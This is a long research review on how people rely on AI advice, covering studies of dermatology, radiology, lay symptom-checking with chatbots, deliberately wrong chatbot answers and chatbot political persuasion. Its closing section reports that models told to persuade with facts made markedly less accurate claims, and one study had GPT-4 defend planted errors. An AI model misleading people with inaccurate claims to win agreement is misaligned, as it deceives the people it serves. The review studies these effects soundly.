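Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, compared lay people with primary care physicians. They randomly assigned participants to see an AI's prediction alone, with a heat map of the image, with similar images, or with a written explanation by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that has since been replaced. An image classifier made the prediction, and GPT-4V justified it whether it was right or wrong. In one case the classifier mistook a harmless mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V described the mole's shape as asymmetrical, a standard warning sign.

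The 623 lay people each looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten of the 12. Their accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8% with its help, but written explanations made its advice more powerful in both directions:

| What lay people saw | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
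| Prediction only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Prediction with written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points | +7.7 points |

The explanations still did more good than harm, because the AI was usually right. If people had reacted the same way to a less accurate AI, a prediction without an explanation would have been better for them only if the AI's accuracy was below about 58%. But the average benefit doesn't help someone with a melanoma that the AI called harmless, and lay people who ask chatbots about their symptoms don't know which answers are wrong.

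The 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming the skin condition in each photograph. Without AI, their first answer was right only 11.5% of the time, and AI advice raised this by 21.5 percentage points. They gained most from the prediction alone and least from written explanations, although the difference was not statistically significant. Wrong advice had almost no effect on their accuracy, which Xu and colleagues take as evidence that expertise protected them.

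However, the physicians had very little accuracy to lose by following the AI. Each saw about 2.5 photographs that the AI got wrong, and at their unaided success rate they would have got about 0.3 of those right. Even a physician who copied every wrong answer would therefore have scored hardly any worse. The public could lose much more because they started at about 70% accuracy.

Xu and colleagues recognise that the two tasks are not comparable, so they also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. More of the students were "deferential", which the paper defines as giving right answers only on photographs where the AI was also right. But a student who ignored the AI and didn't recognise the harder conditions would also meet this definition. The same problem affects the finding that deferential people were less accurate before they saw any advice, since less accurate people are more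 likely to be classed as deferential whatever they do with the advice.

Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, quotes Xu as saying that the groups differ because clinicians check the AI against a diagnosis they already have in mind, while non-experts use its explanation to form an opinion. If so, expertise should protect people less when the advice comes first. Xu and colleagues randomly varied the order, and among physicians who read written explanations, the share who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's advice came first. But each of these groups had only about 19 physicians, so the difference amounts to three or four people.

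### When the AI depends on the user's expertise

A chatbot's advice often depends on information the user supplies, so an expert may get better advice than a novice from the same model. AuntMinnie's *AI diagnostic aid helps novice MRI readers, but experts not so much* reports a test of this by Schramm and colleagues, published in *Radiology* in May 2026. Twelve doctors read 40 difficult brain scans. For each scan, they wrote down what they saw and listed three possible diagnoses. They then read suggestions that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had generated from their description and revised their list. Schramm and colleagues also gave the descriptions to two other models.

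| Readers (four in each group) | Accuracy alone | Accuracy of the three models, using the readers' descriptions | Accuracy with GPT-4.1's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroradiologists | 83.1% | 78.8–83.8% | 87.5% |
| Radiology residents | 59.6% | 71.8–77.6% | 74.4% |
| Neurology and neurosurgery residents | 43.2% | 63.2–67.1% | 62.6% |

The neuroradiologists' gain was small and not statistically significant. The models were no better than the neuroradiologists, who therefore had much less to gain, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that they rejected good advice. The least experienced doctors gained the most, even though they got the worst advice, because that advice was still much better than their own initial judgments.

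### Are people and AI better together?

The two groups of residents ended up about as accurate as the models working from the residents' descriptions. Only the neuroradiologists ended up with a higher score than both the models' and their own unaided score, and because there were only four of them, that could be chance.

Research outside medicine shows a similar pattern. In a 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The losses came mainly in decision tasks, and combinations did relatively better at creating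 content.

A person who knows less than the AI probably also finds it hard to tell which of its answers are wrong. Professionals can fall short of the AI too. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) cites a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians did not reason statistically significantly better with a language model than with conventional resources, although the model did well alone. Chanda and colleagues' figures imply that CORA alone answered about 87% of the questions correctly, so the physicians, who scored 82.6% with its help, would have done better by copying all its answers.

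### Do experts under-rely and novices over-rely?

This doesn't hold as a rule about people. The novices in Jussupow and colleagues' experiment rejected some good advice as well as accepting bad advice, and the specialists who used CORA made both mistakes at similar rates. Among the chest radiologists, neither experience nor skill reliably predicted who would benefit. A proper test would give novices and experts the same questions and advice, and count both kinds of error in each group. Xu and colleagues came closest with their physicians and medical students, but their measure of deference doesn't distinguish following the AI from not knowing the answer.

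The narrower claim that people who know more move less towards advice has better support. Yaniv found this among students, and Logg and colleagues found it among national security professionals. Whether experts move too little depends on how good the adviser is. Physicians using CORA rejected its correct answer 61 times and gave up their own correct answer for its wrong one 17 times, mainly because CORA was right in most of these disagreements. The same habits would have produced mostly over-reliance with a worse system, and would produce even more under-reliance with a better one. Experts who treat AI advice exactly as they did a few years ago may therefore now be giving it too little weight.

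## Members of the public asking chatbots about symptoms

Language models made less accurate suggestions when trainee doctors described brain scans to them than when specialists described the same scans. People who ask a chatbot about their own symptoms usually know far less medicine than a trainee, and many have no diagnosis in mind to check its answer against.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how well members of the public manage when they ask chatbots about symptoms. They asked 1,298 UK adults to each play the patient in one or two of ten written scenarios. In one scenario, a student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants rated the care they needed on a five-point scale, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named all the medical conditions they thought relevant.

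Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each. Four more doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed conditions that might explain the symptoms, and the researchers combined these lists into an answer key.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. One group used GPT-4o, one used Meta's Llama 3, and one used Cohere's Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. People in the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 answers.

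### Where the right answers went missing

Bean and colleagues also gave the models the full scenarios and the same questions with no participant involved. The table shows how often at least one condition from the answer key came up at each stage.

| Stage | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
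| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

On their own, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. The rate was about 26 percentage points lower in their conversations with participants, and at least another 34 points lower in participants' final answers. Even if every correct final answer came from the chatbot, participants left out the relevant condition after about half of the conversations that mentioned it. Command R+ performed worst alone and best in conversation, but its users named the fewest relevant conditions on average, so a better conversation did not guarantee a better final answer.

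The people with chatbots were clearly worse at naming relevant conditions than the control group, although the paper's abstract describes them as "no better than the control group" and news reports repeated this. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which implies that it succeeded less than 50% of the time. It was also more likely to name one of the serious "red flag" conditions that the doctors had listed.

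The scoring probably exaggerates the gap between the models and their users. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the key, and wrong guesses were not penalized, so longer lists had an advantage. Participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average, and some may have read the right one without typing it. But the control group answered the same question under the same scoring rule, so the rule doesn't explain why the control group did better.

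### Why lay users lose good advice

A user has to know what to mention to get a useful answer. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario, and found that 16 began with a message that left out necessary information. In seven of these, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in response to a question from the model. One participant with the gallstones scenario told Command R+ about severe stomach pains but not where the pain was or how often it came, and the model suggested indigestion. A doctor would have asked where the pain was, but a user who doesn't know that location helps to identify gallstones has no reason to mention it.

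The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) reports that two participants who described the same brain bleed to GPT-4o got opposite advice. One wrote of a terrible headache, a stiff neck and eyes that hurt in the light. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and recommended painkillers, rest in a dark room, and seeing a professional if the symptoms persisted. The other also mentioned the stiff neck and the light, but wrote that the headache was the worst ever and had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to go to the emergency room.

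Bean told the newspaper that "very, very small words make very big differences", but the detail that the first participant left out, the headache's sudden onset, is one of the main signs of this kind of bleed. The scenario stated it, and the participant presumably didn't realise that it mattered. GPT-4o still handled the first message badly. It could have asked how the headache began, and a severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also mean meningitis, which GPT-4o raised with the second participant. Models can give different replies to the same message, so a single pair of conversations can't show how much of the difference came from the wording.

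Next, the user has to choose among the suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were in the answer key, compared with 38.7% of the conditions in participants' final answers. Picking at random from the models' suggestions would have given about 34%, so participants' own judgement raised the share by less than five percentage points. One would expect this if people can't tell which of two plausible conditions fits the symptoms better.

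The models made choosing harder for users by mixing good suggestions with bad ones. In two of the 30 conversations, the model gave a correct answer, then added wrong ones as the user provided more details. In two others, it focused on a minor detail of the user's message, such as a mention of Saudi Arabia. Some users coped with such errors. In a conversation about a kidney stone, Llama 3 misinterpreted the symptoms at first, but the participant steered it to the right conclusion.

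A further experiment supports the view that medical knowledge explains the difference. Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with copies of GPT-4o, told them to act as patients with no medical knowledge, and had them consult the same three models. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants. Telling a model to act as if it knows no medicine doesn't remove what it has learned, so the simulated patients could probably still recognise which symptoms and suggestions mattered. They also didn't skim replies, which may account for some of the gap. Simulated patients and people did well on different scenarios, so developers can't rely on simulated patients to find these failures.

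### Too much trust or too little?

Excessive trust can't explain most of the conditions participants missed, because deferring more to the chatbot would have helped them match the answer key. If they had copied out every condition it mentioned, they would have had a match in 66% to 73% of cases, about twice as often as they did, although roughly two-thirds of the conditions on their lists would have been wrong.

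Participants didn't necessarily distrust the chatbot, either. *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself*, a Gavi article by a co-author of the trial, says that participants did not always notice or remember the right diagnosis when it came up. The trial can't distinguish these participants from those who considered the diagnosis and rejected it, because nobody gave an answer before the chat. Attitudes varied. Two participants explained their choices by talking about the model as if it were a person, and one of them said it had seemed confident. Another held back information to test the model's suggestions.

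Users of GPT-4o and Llama 3 were about as confident as the control group in their judgment of how urgent the case was, and users of Command R+ were less confident. But GPT-4o users were more willing than the control group to recommend chatbots for medical purposes, even though they had done worse at naming conditions. They could not have known they had done worse, because they never learned how the control group did.

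### Choosing the right care

For patients, choosing the right level of care matters more than naming the condition. The chatbots made no significant difference to this choice. Across all four groups, participants chose correctly 43.0% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing, and they tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

Poor communication explains only part of this failure, because the models weren't very good at the task on their own. Given the full scenarios, GPT-4o chose the right level of care 64.7% of the time, Command R+ 55.5% and Llama 3 48.8%. Danielle Bitterman, who studies how patients use AI, told the newspaper that models learn mostly from textbooks and case reports, and get little exposure to the less structured decisions that doctors learn to make through experience.

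Rebecca Payne, the trial's lead doctor, warned in the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* that asking a language model about symptoms "can be dangerous". The advice to lie down with a brain bleed is an example of that danger. But the control group chose the wrong care just as often. The trial therefore shows that these chatbots were no improvement on searching the web, but it doesn't show that using them was more dangerous.

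### Objections to the trial

The participants were not ill. Ethan Goh, who evaluates medical AI at Stanford, told the newspaper that people may talk to a chatbot differently about their own health. This could bias the results in either direction. Participants had an advantage over real patients because doctors had already written out their symptoms, including the ones that mattered. But real patients can feel where it hurts and answer questions that a written scenario doesn't cover.

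Participants also had little at stake, since each earned only £2.25. Somebody with chest pain has good reason to read the reply carefully, though they may be too frightened to do so. Low effort probably reduced every group's scores. It's a weaker explanation for the difference between groups, because the control group had the same pay and scenarios. It could still contribute if carelessness does more harm in a chat, where the user has to type out the symptoms.

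The most serious objection is that the researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, and models have improved enormously since then. OpenAI told the newspaper that its newer models make far fewer errors on health questions and are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. Follow-up questions directly address the first half of the problem, that users leave out relevant facts. Better medical knowledge alone would do little for it, since the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time when they had all the facts.

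### Chatbots that ask questions

*Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot built at Google that asks users for missing details. In the main experiment, 130 people discussed their own health questions with this chatbot and with an ordinary version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, in random order. The new chatbot asked a specific clarifying question in 88% of its first replies, compared with 8% for the ordinary one. Conversations about the cause of symptoms lasted about five turns with the new chatbot and three with the ordinary one. Participants rated the new chatbot as more helpful and better tailored to their situation, but had no clear preference about which to use next time.

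The experiment shows that people will answer a chatbot's questions, but it doesn't show that they benefit, because it didn't measure whether anybody reached the right diagnosis. People's willingness to answer also depended on the layout. In an earlier round of interviews, the chatbot placed its questions inside or after long answers, and only one of ten people replied to them directly. One person thought they were rhetorical. For the main experiment, Sayres and colleagues put the questions in the chat and the answer in a separate column.

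Answering questions first may also make people check a chatbot's answer less. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), Zheng, Zheng and colleagues gave 180 people everyday tasks with fixed requirements, such as choosing a smart lock that could be installed within a week. Half of the participants first answered two questions about their preferences. Everyone then saw three prepared answers, two of which broke a requirement.

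| | No questions first | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reading the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a sound answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a flawed answer unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because answers that followed the questions also matched people's preferences. But acceptance of flawed answers rose almost as much as acceptance of sound ones, so the questions did not help people tell the two apart. People were more likely to accept a flawed answer when the mistake concerned something the assistant had asked about (60%, compared with 43% for other mistakes).

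These were not medical decisions, but if clarifying questions also make people more likely to accept a chatbot's suggestions about symptoms, the effects would be mixed. Many of Bean and colleagues' participants left out a correct suggestion, and greater acceptance would have helped them, but it would harm people whose chatbot was wrong.

### Results with newer systems

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) tested the health service OpenAI launched in January 2026. The researchers wrote 60 cases, presented each in 16 variations, and found that the system recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. It recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions, but in some cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, it advised seeing a doctor within a day or two. In borderline cases, its advice often changed,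 usually towards less urgent care, when the description included relatives or friends playing down the symptoms. A user who repeats a relative's reassurance may therefore get worse advice even if they describe all their symptoms. However, no lay users took part, and *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the format of such tests contributes to the failures they find.

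In *SymptomAI* (2026), Gemini's first five suggestions included the right diagnosis for 91.5% of short written cases, but for only 72.6% of 1,228 conversations with members of the public. The researchers attribute the lower figure to the ambiguity of lay people's reports. The conversations may also have involved harder cases, so the 19-point gap is only a rough guide to how much information is lost. The figures don't show which diagnosis users believed afterwards.

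In the most realistic test so far, Google's AMIE, a system built to take medical histories, interviewed 98 patients by text before their appointments at a Boston clinic in 2025. According to Libnanews' *AMIE*, the final diagnosis was AMIE's first suggestion in 56% of cases, among its first three in 75%, and among its first seven in 90%. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), doctors reported that patients who had talked to AMIE arrived with a clearer account of their problem.

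AMIE's results suggest that a system that asks good questions can get much of the necessary information from a lay person. But a doctor, rather than the patient, chose among seven possible diagnoses at the appointment, and another doctor watched every conversation live and added clarifications to five of them. The study also had no comparison group, as Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) notes. Google has since begun a US-wide trial comparing AI-supported visits with ordinary ones, according to Portfolio's *Meglepő klinikai vizsgálat* (2026).

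The gap has probably narrowed in the first stage, where the model needs the relevant symptoms, because newer chatbots ask more questions and people answer them. None of these studies shows that it has narrowed in the second stage, where users working alone must recognise the right suggestion and act on it, and where Bean and colleagues found the larger loss. Measuring any change there requires another trial in which lay people give their own final answers. Newsmax's *Study* (2026) reports that Bean's team plans to repeat its study in other countries and over time. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* describes a completed trial that compared lay people using a language model with others using an internet search.

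## Users who follow wrong chatbot answers

Many people in Bean and colleagues' symptom trial would have matched the answer key more often if they had copied the chatbot. Two sets of experiments from 2026 measured the harm of copying a chatbot when it is wrong by deliberately giving people wrong answers.

### Questions about films

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people across five experiments the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Participants could always say "I don't know" or leave a blank. Some could also see answers from a language model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose the questions because this model nearly always got them wrong, but participants didn't know that, or which model it was.

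In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could ask it declined 6%. The model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with new participants, and anyone who asked the AI a question saw one of three saved answers to it. The rates in the second experiment were 44% without the AI and 3% with it.

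The other three experiments also measured accuracy. Half the participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money for saying "I don't know".

| Experiment | Payment for accuracy | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Right without AI | Right with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment rule stated once (812 people) | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
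| | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Payment rule repeated with every question (843 people) | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| As above, but AI answer shown without a request (853 people) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Without payment, people answered 27.5% of the questions correctly on their own and 9.2% with the AI, averaged over the three experiments. So besides filling in blanks, the AI led people to miss questions they would otherwise have answered correctly. Two of the 18 saved AI answers were acceptable under the researchers' own key, so anyone who always copied the AI would have scored about 11%.

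In the first of these three experiments, people also rated their confidence in each answer. Without the AI or payment, their confidence averaged 30 out of 100, close to the 28% of questions they got right. With the AI, it averaged 76, although they got only 10% right. This gap between confidence and accuracy is far larger than the one Fernandes and colleagues found among people using ChatGPT for logic problems.

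The scoring probably exaggerates the drop in accuracy. For the question about Monica's vehicle, the answer key accepted "a car", which is easy to guess. A participant who copied the AI's "Fiat 500" presumably got no credit, despite knowing at least as much about the film as someone who guessed "a car". This doesn't affect the results for confidence or for "I don't know" answers.

Showing the answer automatically made little difference compared with letting people ask for it, probably because people who had to ask did so for about five of the six questions.

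With payment, people asked for the AI's answer less often, and those with access to it were 5 to 7 percentage points more accurate. In the last two experiments, payment didn't improve accuracy among people without the AI, so it probably worked by making people more willing to overrule the AI. Marcoccia and colleagues didn't record whether anyone looked up the answers elsewhere, but if payment had just made people search more, it should have helped both groups. They had predicted that payment would do less to encourage "I don't know" answers among people with the AI, but none of the three experiments supported this.

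### Reasoning puzzles

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used puzzles with an intuitive but wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

In their first experiment, 359 people each solved seven such puzzles in a laboratory. Two-thirds of the participants could consult GPT-4o in a chat window. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation.

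| | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Share of puzzles on which people consulted it | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| Share of consultations in which they followed it | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Accuracy on all puzzles, consulted or not | 71.0% | 31.5% |

People without the chatbot got 45.8% of their answers right. Access to it raised people's overall confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, and those who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident.

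Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", defined as adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. But the 79.8% figure overstates how often the chatbot changed people's minds. Many people would have given the same wrong answers anyway, and nobody recorded an answer before consulting the chatbot. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of its influence. If the chatbot affected only the puzzles on which people consulted it, then in about 27% of those cases it led them to give a wrong answer when they would otherwise have given a right one.

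The experiment also did not measure how closely people examined the answers. Shaw and Nave count following any wrong answer as surrender, even if the person read the explanation carefully and found it convincing.

People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. Those one standard deviation higher in trust had about three and a half times the odds of doing so. Those one standard deviation higher in fluid intelligence, which Shaw and Nave measured with a two-minute reasoning test, had about a quarter of the odds. People who enjoy effortful thinking consulted the chatbot less and did better when it was wrong, but those who did consult it were not reliably better at resisting its wrong answers. In a second experiment, with 485 people, trust again predicted following the chatbot, but intelligence did not. When Shaw and Nave pooled the data from all the experiments, intelligence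 and enjoyment of thinking both predicted more resistance to wrong answers.

Fluid intelligence probably helps users reject wrong chatbot answers because someone who can solve the puzzle can also see that the answer is wrong. That ability is actual rather than perceived expertise. Shaw and Nave suggest that people's beliefs about their own reasoning ability also matter, but they did not test this.

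The second experiment also limited some people to 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit made them less accurate, but there was no reliable sign that it made them worse at telling the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones. Even people with unlimited time followed 80% of the right answers and 75% of the wrong ones.

Payment and feedback together had a much larger effect. In the third experiment, with 450 people, about half earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had got it right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they consulted, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed slightly more of the right answers (92.2%, compared with 87.6%), so they were more selective, not just more suspicious. Since the same people got both the money and the feedback, the experiment can't show which made the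 difference. When the chatbot was wrong, they still got only 45.5% of the puzzles right, compared with 64.2% when they worked without it.

### Is it irrational to follow a chatbot that turns out to be wrong?

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their results can't reflect sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. But whether delegating was sensible depends on what participants could have known, and they got no feedback on a topic, film trivia, that chatbots usually handle well. When the researchers put the same six questions to newer models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each got five right by the answer key, so confidence of 76 out of 100 would have been close to either model's accuracy.

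The payment rule also suggests that participants misjudged how good the AI was. A right answer won 10 cents and a wrong one lost 10 cents, so answering was worthwhile whenever someone was more than 50% likely to be right. Paid participants with the AI were 74% confident on average, so answering made sense given what they believed. They lost about 38 cents each over the six questions, compared with about 7 cents for people without the AI, and had little opportunity to discover how good the AI was.

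Suppose instead that a chatbot gets 90 out of 100 questions right. A user who copies every answer scores 90. A more careful user rejects half of the ten wrong answers, but also 10% of the right ones. This user keeps 81 right answers and has 14 questions to work out alone. Getting 60% of those right adds 8.4, for a total of 89.4, which is slightly lower than the score of the user who copied every answer.

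To see when checking pays, let *a* be the share of questions the chatbot gets right and *q* the share the user gets right when working alone. Let *c* be the share of the chatbot's wrong answers that the user sets aside, and *r* the share of its right answers that they set aside. The user's score is

*a*(1 − *r*) + *q*[*ar* + (1 − *a*)*c*]

and this is higher than *a*, the score from copying everything, when

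*c* / *r* > [*a* / (1 − *a*)] × [(1 − *q*) / *q*].

In the example, the right-hand side is 9 × 2/3, or 6. To gain from checking, the user has to be more than six times as likely to set aside a wrong answer as a right one, but was only five times as likely. If the chatbot got 99 questions right, the ratio would have to be above 66. If it got only 50 right, a user could reject answers at random and still gain, because they are more accurate than the chatbot. The formula assumes that the user does equally well on the questions the chatbot gets right and the ones it gets wrong. If the ones it gets wrong are also harder for people, checking helps even less.

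Whether people score higher by judging a chatbot's answers than by copying them all depends on how often the chatbot is right. When Shaw and Nave's paid participants consulted the chatbot, they accepted 92.2% of its right answers and replaced 37.1% of its wrong ones with the right answer. At those rates, they would score about 65% with a chatbot that was right half the time, as in the experiment, compared with 50% for copying every answer. With a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, they would score about 87%, three points below copying. The two approaches would score the same with a chatbot that was right about 83% of the time. In practice, people who were getting feedback would probably reject fewer answers from a better chatbot.

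In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people with access to a chatbot that was wrong half the time still got more puzzles right overall than people without it, about 51% compared with 46%, because its right answers raised their scores more than its wrong answers lowered them. Shaw and Nave write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational".

Experiments that choose questions the AI gets wrong, or instruct it to answer wrongly, show how people respond to errors but not how often errors harm them. Copying GPT-5.5's answers to the film questions would have given people about three times as many correct answers as they got alone, whereas copying Step 3.5 Flash's answers cut accuracy to about a third.

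One wrong answer about a drug dose can do more harm than nine right answers do good. In such cases it makes sense to check answers even if checking lowers the average score. But people who feel equally sure of right and wrong answers need a cue to which ones to check, such as a hedge that appears mainly on doubtful answers or a source they can look up.

### How often people check in real conversations

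Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied how users replied to chatbot answers. They collected 489,283 pairs of answers and replies from two public datasets, mostly of conversations with ChatGPT, and used a language model to classify the replies. In about three-quarters of the pairs, the user was responding to a claim or recommendation that they could have checked. Users visibly questioned it in 28.7% of those pairs, either by asking for evidence or confirmation ("Are you sure?") or by disputing it, and continued without visibly questioning it in the rest.

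The transcripts don't show whether users looked an answer up before replying, so we can't conclude that people accept 71% of answers blindly. Biswas and Lin also did not measure whether the answers were correct, so carrying on may often have been the right choice. People who left without replying are not in the data. Some of the conversations were ones users had chosen to share publicly, and these may not be typical.

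How often users questioned answers also varied widely between conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five replies of the relevant kind, users questioned more than 70% of the answers. Such conversations were more common when people wanted technical help (14%) or information (12%) than when they wanted help with writing (5%). This could be because people check more where a mistake matters or is easy to notice, as when code doesn't run, or because chatbots make more mistakes on those topics.

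The chatbots gave users little to check. About 32% of their answers referred to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. The first figure is probably too high, because about a third of the matches in a small audit were false. After correcting for that, appeals to authority were still about 16 times as common as web addresses. The second figure may be too low, because some links that were visible on screen may be missing from the saved conversations. A user without a link can search independently, but asking the chatbot again is easier.

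### Asking the chatbot about its own mistakes

Asking again doesn't help much if the chatbot defends its mistake. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded the clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting of 77 people who worked with GPT-4 on longer tasks. The participants ranked items for surviving on the moon or in a desert, summarised a scientific article, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers planted errors in GPT-4's answers, including 11 in the summary and 20 in the travel advice, and told it to defend them. They measured over-reliance mainly by how many of these errors remained in people's finished work.

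People who kept more of the chatbot's errors tended to paste whole paragraphs without editing them, or to return to the chatbot for each item they ranked. Those who kept fewer often read the task closely before starting and edited what they pasted. Several said they had first formed a rough idea of their own answer.

But some people who over-relied did question the chatbot. One group of nine, all working on the survival task, paused for a long time and wrote follow-up questions, but still relied heavily on GPT-4's ranking. One of their questions was "But there is no air on the moon?", a good objection to GPT-4's claim that matches would be crucial there. One participant reported telling GPT-4 why they disagreed and then being convinced by its reply. Under Shaw and Nave's measure, this would count as surrender, even though the participant had noticed the problem and argued about it.

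The study has clear limits. Participants had 15 minutes per task and were told to use the chatbot, which would encourage anyone to paste its answers and move on. The patterns are correlations that Liu and colleagues found by searching many possible clusters. A chatbot that hadn't been instructed to defend its errors might also have corrected its error about the air. But participants could use a search engine, which was open beside the chatbot, and a search would have given the nine who doubted the chatbot an independent second opinion.

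## Chatbots persuading people on political issues

Experimenters can count how many people accept a chatbot's wrong answer to a film trivia question or logic puzzle. Most political questions have no agreed answer, so researchers instead tell the chatbot to argue for a position and measure how far people's opinions move towards it. If relative expertise causes this movement, a chatbot should persuade people most on subjects they know little about.

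### Source credibility and the elaboration likelihood model

Psychologists studied how a speaker's credibility affects persuasion long before chatbots existed. In a 1951 experiment, Hovland and Weiss gave students the same articles but attributed them to different sources. For instance, some students were told that an article on atomic submarines came from the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and others that it came from the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. More students changed their opinions when the source was credible, though the difference had disappeared four weeks later. Credibility combines expertise (whether the speaker knows the truth) with trustworthiness (whether the speaker will tell it), and a source can have one without the other.

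*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) summarises Petty and Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model as two routes to persuasion. People weigh the arguments on the central route and use shortcuts, such as whether the speaker seems credible, on the peripheral route. They are more likely to take the central route if they have the motivation and ability to think a message through, and ability depends partly on what they already know.

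People can also use the number of arguments as a shortcut. In a 1984 experiment, Petty and Cacioppo had students read three or nine arguments for a new university exam. When the exam would not affect them, nine arguments persuaded them more than three, even if the arguments were weak. When the exam would affect them, they paid more attention to the quality of the arguments.

The model therefore predicts that people who know little about a subject will rely more on signs of expertise and on the number of arguments. It doesn't predict that they will always be easier to persuade, because good arguments can also persuade well-informed people.

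### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of political persuasion by chatbots. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, in which the model was instructed to argue for that position. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

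The researchers randomly varied the model, its training and its instructions. The instructions named one of eight strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values, or presenting facts and evidence. The basic instructions only told the model to be as persuasive as possible.

| Change | Extra persuasion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 in conversation, instead of a 200-word message it had written | 3.6 |
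| March 2025 version of GPT-4o, instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Open-weight models with a second model choosing their most persuasive replies | 2.3 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, instead of the basic instructions | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Tailoring arguments to the listener's opinions or background | 0.4 |

OpenAI has since replaced both GPT models. The estimate for computing power comes from a trend across models, and that trend was less clear among models that AI companies had trained with their own methods.

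Instructing the chatbot to use facts and evidence worked best of the eight strategies, moving opinions by 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for the basic instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues counted the factual claims in the conversations and found that strategies that produced more claims also persuaded people more, by about 0.3 points for each extra claim. The correlation was 0.76, but this estimate is imprecise because it is based on only eight strategies, and its interval runs from 0.05 to 0.99.

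### The accuracy of persuasive claims

A version of GPT-4o with web search rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages. It rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not, but claims were less accurate in the most persuasive settings. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies. With the same instructions, GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

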